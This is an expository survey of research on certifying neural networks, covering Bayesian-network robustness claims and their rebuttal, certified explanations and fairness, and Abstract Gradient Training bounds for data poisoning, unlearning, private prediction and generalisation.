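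If all the data lie on a line in a plane, a network that fits them perfectly has zero loss everywhere on the line, so its loss can only rise in directions that leave the line. The data don't determine the network's output there, so for any network whose output slopes up on one side of the line, another fits the data equally well and slopes down. If the posterior gives such pairs equal weight, the slopes cancel. The 2020 paper proved that the opposite network exists but only conjectured that the slopes cancel. The extended version proved that they do under certain conditions.

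The proof uses the fact that a BNN with infinitely wide layers behaves like a Gaussian process. The average prediction of a Gaussian process at *x* is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points *xᵢ*. In a simple case, each similarity depends only on the dot product *x · xᵢ*. If a direction *v* is at right angles to the data, the slope of each term along *v* is proportional to *v · xᵢ*, which is zero for every training point, so the average prediction has zero slope along *v*.

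This requires infinitely wide layers, independent normal priors, the exact posterior and data that lie in a flat subspace. For the rest of the gradient to vanish, the BNN must also fit perfectly wherever data can occur, which generally takes unlimited data. Real images don't lie in a flat subspace, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately in many other cases.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the slope of the prediction at points where data can occur. The prediction can be flat at an image and still change sharply a short distance away. Wicker and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the theorem doesn't show that any particular BNN is free of adversarial examples.

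Bortolussi and colleagues tested finite networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, the attack failed on 86.4% of images for a BNN trained with HMC, 50.8% for one trained with variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. The BNN trained with HMC was less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images, at 91.4% compared with 98.4%.

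Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, dispute the experimental evidence. They found that flaws in the published code weakened the attacks. The code twice applied softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Very large scores also caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero, so the attack often had no gradient to follow. After they fixed these problems, accuracy under PGD fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.19% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference.

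They also found that the code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, whereas an attacker should use the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction, which is the BNN's output. This criticism seems to apply to the 86.4% result too, because Bortolussi and colleagues define their attacks using the average of the gradients.

Feng and colleagues then trained new BNNs with four inference methods. At the perturbation sizes researchers usually test, PGD reduced every BNN's accuracy to below 7%, and ordinary networks did about as badly. BNNs and ordinary networks did not differ significantly under smaller perturbations either. The BNNs' uncertainty was not a reliable way to detect the attacks. On a score where random rejection would get 50 and a perfect detector 87.5, HMC scored 60 on MNIST against the team's strongest attack, and one form of variational inference scored 20.

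Feng and colleagues say they don't dispute the theorem. But their results are strong evidence that it doesn't protect the finite BNNs people can train today, and they weaken one of the thesis's reasons for preferring BNNs. Wicker's certificates are unaffected, because they bound the output for every permitted input and don't depend on an attack failing. But those in the thesis cover much smaller changes than the usual tests: 0.1 rather than 0.3 on MNIST, and 1/255 rather than 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

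## Certifying explanations, fairness and the training process

To certify Bayesian networks, Wicker had to bound a network's output while both its inputs and weights varied. From 2022, he and his co-authors applied the same arithmetic first to the gradients used to explain a network's decisions and then to training itself.

### Explanations and fairness

A common way to explain a prediction is to calculate its gradient with respect to the input. This shows which pixels, or which facts about a loan applicant, would change the prediction most. But a tiny change to the input or the network's weights can produce a very different explanation. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, a December 2022 preprint that ML Anthology lists under the 2023 ICLR conference, Wicker, Heo, Costabello and Weller bounded how much an explanation can change. Their program passes intervals forward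 through the network to bound its output, then backward through the gradient calculation. Engineers can also add the bound to the training objective to make the network's explanations more stable. Theirs was the only training method in the comparison that produced certified explanations on all six datasets.

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, for example by giving nearly the same score to two loan applicants who differ only in sex. In the 2023 fairness paper, written while Wicker was at the Turing, he, Piratla and Weller certified this property for a whole sample of people and for every population close to it. They measured closeness by Wasserstein distance, roughly how much one would have to alter the people in one population to obtain the other. For a model with fixed weights, their method bounds how much the prediction can vary among people similar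 to each person in the sample, then searches nearby populations for the worst result. Earlier methods tried to certify fairness for every possible person and could handle only a few dozen hidden neurons. The new method worked on networks several orders of magnitude larger.

### Abstract Gradient Training

Training consists mostly of calculating gradients, so the explanation paper's bounds on gradients made it possible to certify training as well. The training program takes a batch of examples, averages the gradients of the error with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this until the network performs well. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) runs alongside this program and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. No permitted change to the training data could push a weight outside its limits, so together the limits enclose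 the reachable parameter set. Sosnin and colleagues described AGT in full in their November 2025 framework paper, which built on two 2024 preprints.

The user first specifies which change to the data to allow: altering up to *n* examples within set limits, removing up to *n* examples, or replacing up to *n* examples with anything. AGT assumes that the starting weights, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate stay the same. A certificate therefore doesn't cover a second training run with different random starting weights.

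AGT then bounds the gradient for each example in a batch. It passes intervals for the weights forward and then backward through the network, along with intervals for the example if its contents may change. The explanation paper bounded gradients with respect to the network's inputs and internal values, and AGT extends this to the weights.

AGT combines these gradients into a bound on the update, using a method that depends on the permitted change. If *n* examples may be removed, it finds the upper limit for each weight by dropping the *n* smallest gradients and averaging the rest. If *n* examples may change slightly, it adds the *n* largest increases that those changes could cause. Replacement is harder because a new example could have a very large gradient. The engineer therefore has to clip every gradient value to between −*κ* and *κ* during training, so that *n* new examples can add at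 most *nκ* to the sum.

These bounds are cautious because AGT chooses the worst *n* examples separately for each weight, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all the weights. AGT also allows *n* altered examples in every batch, but an attacker could put every change into a single batch, so a certificate for the whole dataset still covers only *n* examples.

If the average gradient lies between *g_L* and *g_U* and the learning rate is *α*, the new limits on a weight are

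*θ_L − αg_U* and *θ_U − αg_L*.

AGT carries these limits into the next step. After the last step, it runs a new input through the network with every weight represented as an interval. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest for every other class, no permitted change to the data could have altered the prediction.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer fits the model *y = θx* to two points, both with *x* = 1. One has the label 1, and an attacker can set the other's label anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The error is half the squared difference between prediction and label, averaged over the points. Its gradient is *θ − m*, where *m* is the average label and lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

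Training starts at *θ* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. The first gradient lies between −1.05 and −0.95, so the first step puts *θ* between 0.475 and 0.525. This range is exact. For the second step, interval arithmetic gives a gradient between 0.475 − 1.05 = −0.575 and 0.525 − 0.95 = −0.425. Subtracting half of this from the old range puts *θ* between 0.6875 and 0.8125.

The true range is narrower, from 0.7125 to 0.7875, because *θ* is exactly 0.75*m* after two steps. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because the old *θ* appears twice in the update, as the starting point and inside the gradient. A high *θ* also has a high gradient, which pulls it back down, but interval arithmetic allows a high starting point to be combined with a low gradient.

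The error compounds with every step. After *t* steps the interval is 0.1 × (1.5^*t* − 1) wide, or about 5.7 after ten steps, while the true range is never wider than 0.1.

Suppose the engineer stops after two steps and asks for a prediction at *x* = 2. AGT bounds the prediction between 1.375 and 1.625, so it can certify that the prediction lies between 1.3 and 1.7, but not between 1.4 and 1.6, although both statements are true.

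### Poisoning, unlearning and private prediction

The same limits on the weights support several kinds of certificate. For data poisoning, the user specifies bounded changes or replacements to the training data, and the certificate limits the harm an attacker could do with them, such as by guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on test data or a maximum error. In a backdoor attack, poisoned data cause the model to misbehave when an input contains a particular trigger. To rule this out, AGT lets the test input vary as well.

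Machine unlearning means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their records. The usual method is to retrain the model without those examples, which takes time. If AGT shows that removing up to *n* examples can't change an answer, the company can keep giving that answer while it retrains. But the old weights still depend on the deleted records, and Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fit existing definitions of unlearning.

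Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) describe a further use in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*. Some systems split their data among several models so that a deletion request takes only one model offline. An attacker can shut down a system of *d* models with roughly *d* log *d* deletion requests. If each model can still give certified answers after *k* requests, the attacker needs roughly *kd* log(*kd*) requests.

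Their main subject is private prediction, which adds random noise to a model's answers so that they reveal little about any one person in the training data. The standard is differential privacy, which in its simplest form requires that changing one person's data multiply the probability of any answer by at most *e^ε*, so a smaller *ε* means more privacy. The amount of noise depends on how much one person's data could change the answer. For a yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0, the usual method assumes the worst case, a change of 1.

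AGT can often show that the worst case is impossible. If it proves that replacing up to *n* examples can't change an answer, then a quantity called the smooth sensitivity is at most *e^(−βn)*, where *β* can be as large as *ε*/6. The system can then add noise from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 6/*ε* times this bound.

For example, if *ε* = 2 and AGT certifies an answer for 15 replacements, the smooth sensitivity is at most *e*^−5, or 0.0067, and the Cauchy noise has a scale of about 0.02. This noise would flip the answer about 1.3% of the time, compared with 18% for the usual method, which adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.5. But if AGT can't certify the answer for even one replacement, the Cauchy noise would flip it about 45% of the time. The AGT-based method therefore helps when most answers are far from the decision boundary.

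### Results and running costs

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal TMLR in 2025, provides the main evidence on poisoning. In its simplest test, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicts household electricity use from a dataset of about two million records. The bounds on the error were still informative when an attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 records in a batch. Larger networks and higher learning rates loosened the bounds, while larger batches tightened them when the number of poisoned records stayed the same.

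In another test, on retinal scans, the team first trained a network without any examples of drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. They then added those scans and retrained only the fully connected part of the network, in batches of 6,000. An attacker would have to mislabel at least 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, for the guaranteed accuracy to fall to the network's accuracy before retraining. Protection against backdoors was much weaker. Even without poisoned data, changing each pixel of a test image by 0.009 brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%.

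On MNIST, the team compared AGT with Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that trains thousands of models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes. With 3,000 models, this defence gave stronger guarantees than AGT however many labels the attacker flipped. According to the framework paper, it took about 20 hours, while AGT took a few seconds. AGT also doesn't change the training method, apart from clipping where replacements are allowed, so an engineer can use it to examine an existing model.

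Wicker and colleagues tested private prediction on synthetic data, the retinal scans and 40,000 film reviews. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model without noise at values of *ε* up to ten times smaller than the usual method needed. Their introduction lists large language models among the models tested, but the film-review test used GPT-2 only to turn each review into 768 numbers. AGT bounded the training of a separate network with 100 hidden neurons, or about 77,000 parameters.

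The largest network that the team partly retrained under AGT was PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from camera images. It has convolutional layers with up to 64 filters and fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. The team froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest on a video with difficult lighting, in batches of 10,000. In one example, an attacker could alter 300 steering labels per batch by up to 0.01. The bounds loosened as the number of altered labels rose, at a rate that depended heavily on the size of each change.

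Interval-based AGT usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But the training runs in the framework paper were short. Its settings imply only three updates each for the MNIST and film-review models, with every update using the whole dataset. The electricity model had about 200 updates. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than engineers normally use.

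### The dispute over growing bounds

Kwiatkowska, Wicker's former supervisor, co-wrote the main criticism of these bounds. In *MIBP-Cert*, first released as *BiCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) argue that interval bounds on parameters can only grow during training. Each step adds the learning rate times the width of the gradient interval to the width of the parameter interval, so the parameter interval never shrinks, even when training is converging. They had found the same problem in FullCert, their own earlier method.

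They fix this by treating each training step as one exact optimisation problem, which accounts for the old weight appearing twice. For each weight, they solve the problem once for the lowest possible new value and once for the highest, and pass only those limits to the next step. In the example above, this would give the correct range of 0.7125 to 0.7875.

Lorenz and colleagues compared the methods on a small two-dimensional dataset with 100 training points. When every point could move by up to 0.01, their method certified correct answers for 81.4% of test points, compared with 69.0% for AGT. For changes ten or a hundred times smaller, the methods were about equal. Their method took about 19 seconds per pass through the data for the smallest changes, while AGT took 0.04 seconds. The comparison let the attacker alter every point, so it didn't test AGT's ability to limit the number of poisoned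 examples.

In the framework paper, Sosnin and colleagues replied that the rival method covers only bounded changes to all training examples and handles one training step at a time. They presented a version of AGT that treats the whole training run as a single optimisation problem, and tested it on a model with 10 parameters and 128 training examples, one of which could have the wrong label. The total width of the parameter limits was 15.3, compared with 339.7 using intervals, but the running time rose from 2.2 seconds to 54 minutes. The limits were exact, because for each one the team found a label such that reversing it moved the parameter to that limit.

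The reply is only partly convincing. The published version of *MIBP-Cert* covers more kinds of change than the reply suggests, including missing survey answers and attacks that alter only a limited number of values. Lorenz and colleagues also say they could link the steps together in principle, but that the calculation would be too large. More importantly, the criticism still applies to the interval version of AGT, which all the larger case studies in the framework paper use. The exact version avoids the problem, but has been shown to work only on very small models.

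### Work published in 2026

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the framework paper in 2026. Sosnin and Tsay continued the work on exact bounds without Wicker. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) gives exact results for certain linear models. Wicker co-wrote *Provably Safe Model Updates* with Leo Elmecker-Plakolm, Pierre Fasterling, Sosnin and Tsay. Its method optimises intervals over a network's weights. He also returned to differential privacy in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, a preprint with Mihnea Ghitu.

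In October, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) applied AGT to a question that involves no attacker: how much worse will a model do on new data than on its training data? A classical result links this difference, the generalisation gap, to stability. If replacing any one training example barely changes the model's errors, the expected gap is small. Proving stability for every possible dataset usually requires strong assumptions about the training method or gives a bound too large to be useful.

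AGT can bound stability near the dataset an engineer actually has. To extend the result to other datasets, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker borrowed smooth sensitivity from the work on privacy. They bound the effect of replacing more and more examples, but give less weight to datasets that differ more from the original. The largest weighted value, *B*, then limits the expected gap. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

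expected gap ≤ *B* × exp(*β*√(*N* ln(1/*δ*)/2) + *Nβ*²/8),

where *N* is the number of training examples and *β* controls how quickly the weights fall. With their default of *β* = 1/√*N* and 95% confidence, the exponential multiplies *B* by about 3.9, whatever the size of the dataset.

They tested the method on synthetic data, on images and on small classifiers that detect hate speech from the outputs of Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other computed bounds that are guaranteed to hold. As in the film-review test, AGT covered only the classifier on top of the language model. The main result bounds the average gap over possible training datasets, and their bound for a particular trained model is much looser. The bounds also loosen as networks get deeper or training gets longer, because the method still relies on intervals. A smaller bound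 may therefore mean only that AGT was more precise, rather than that the model will do better on new data.
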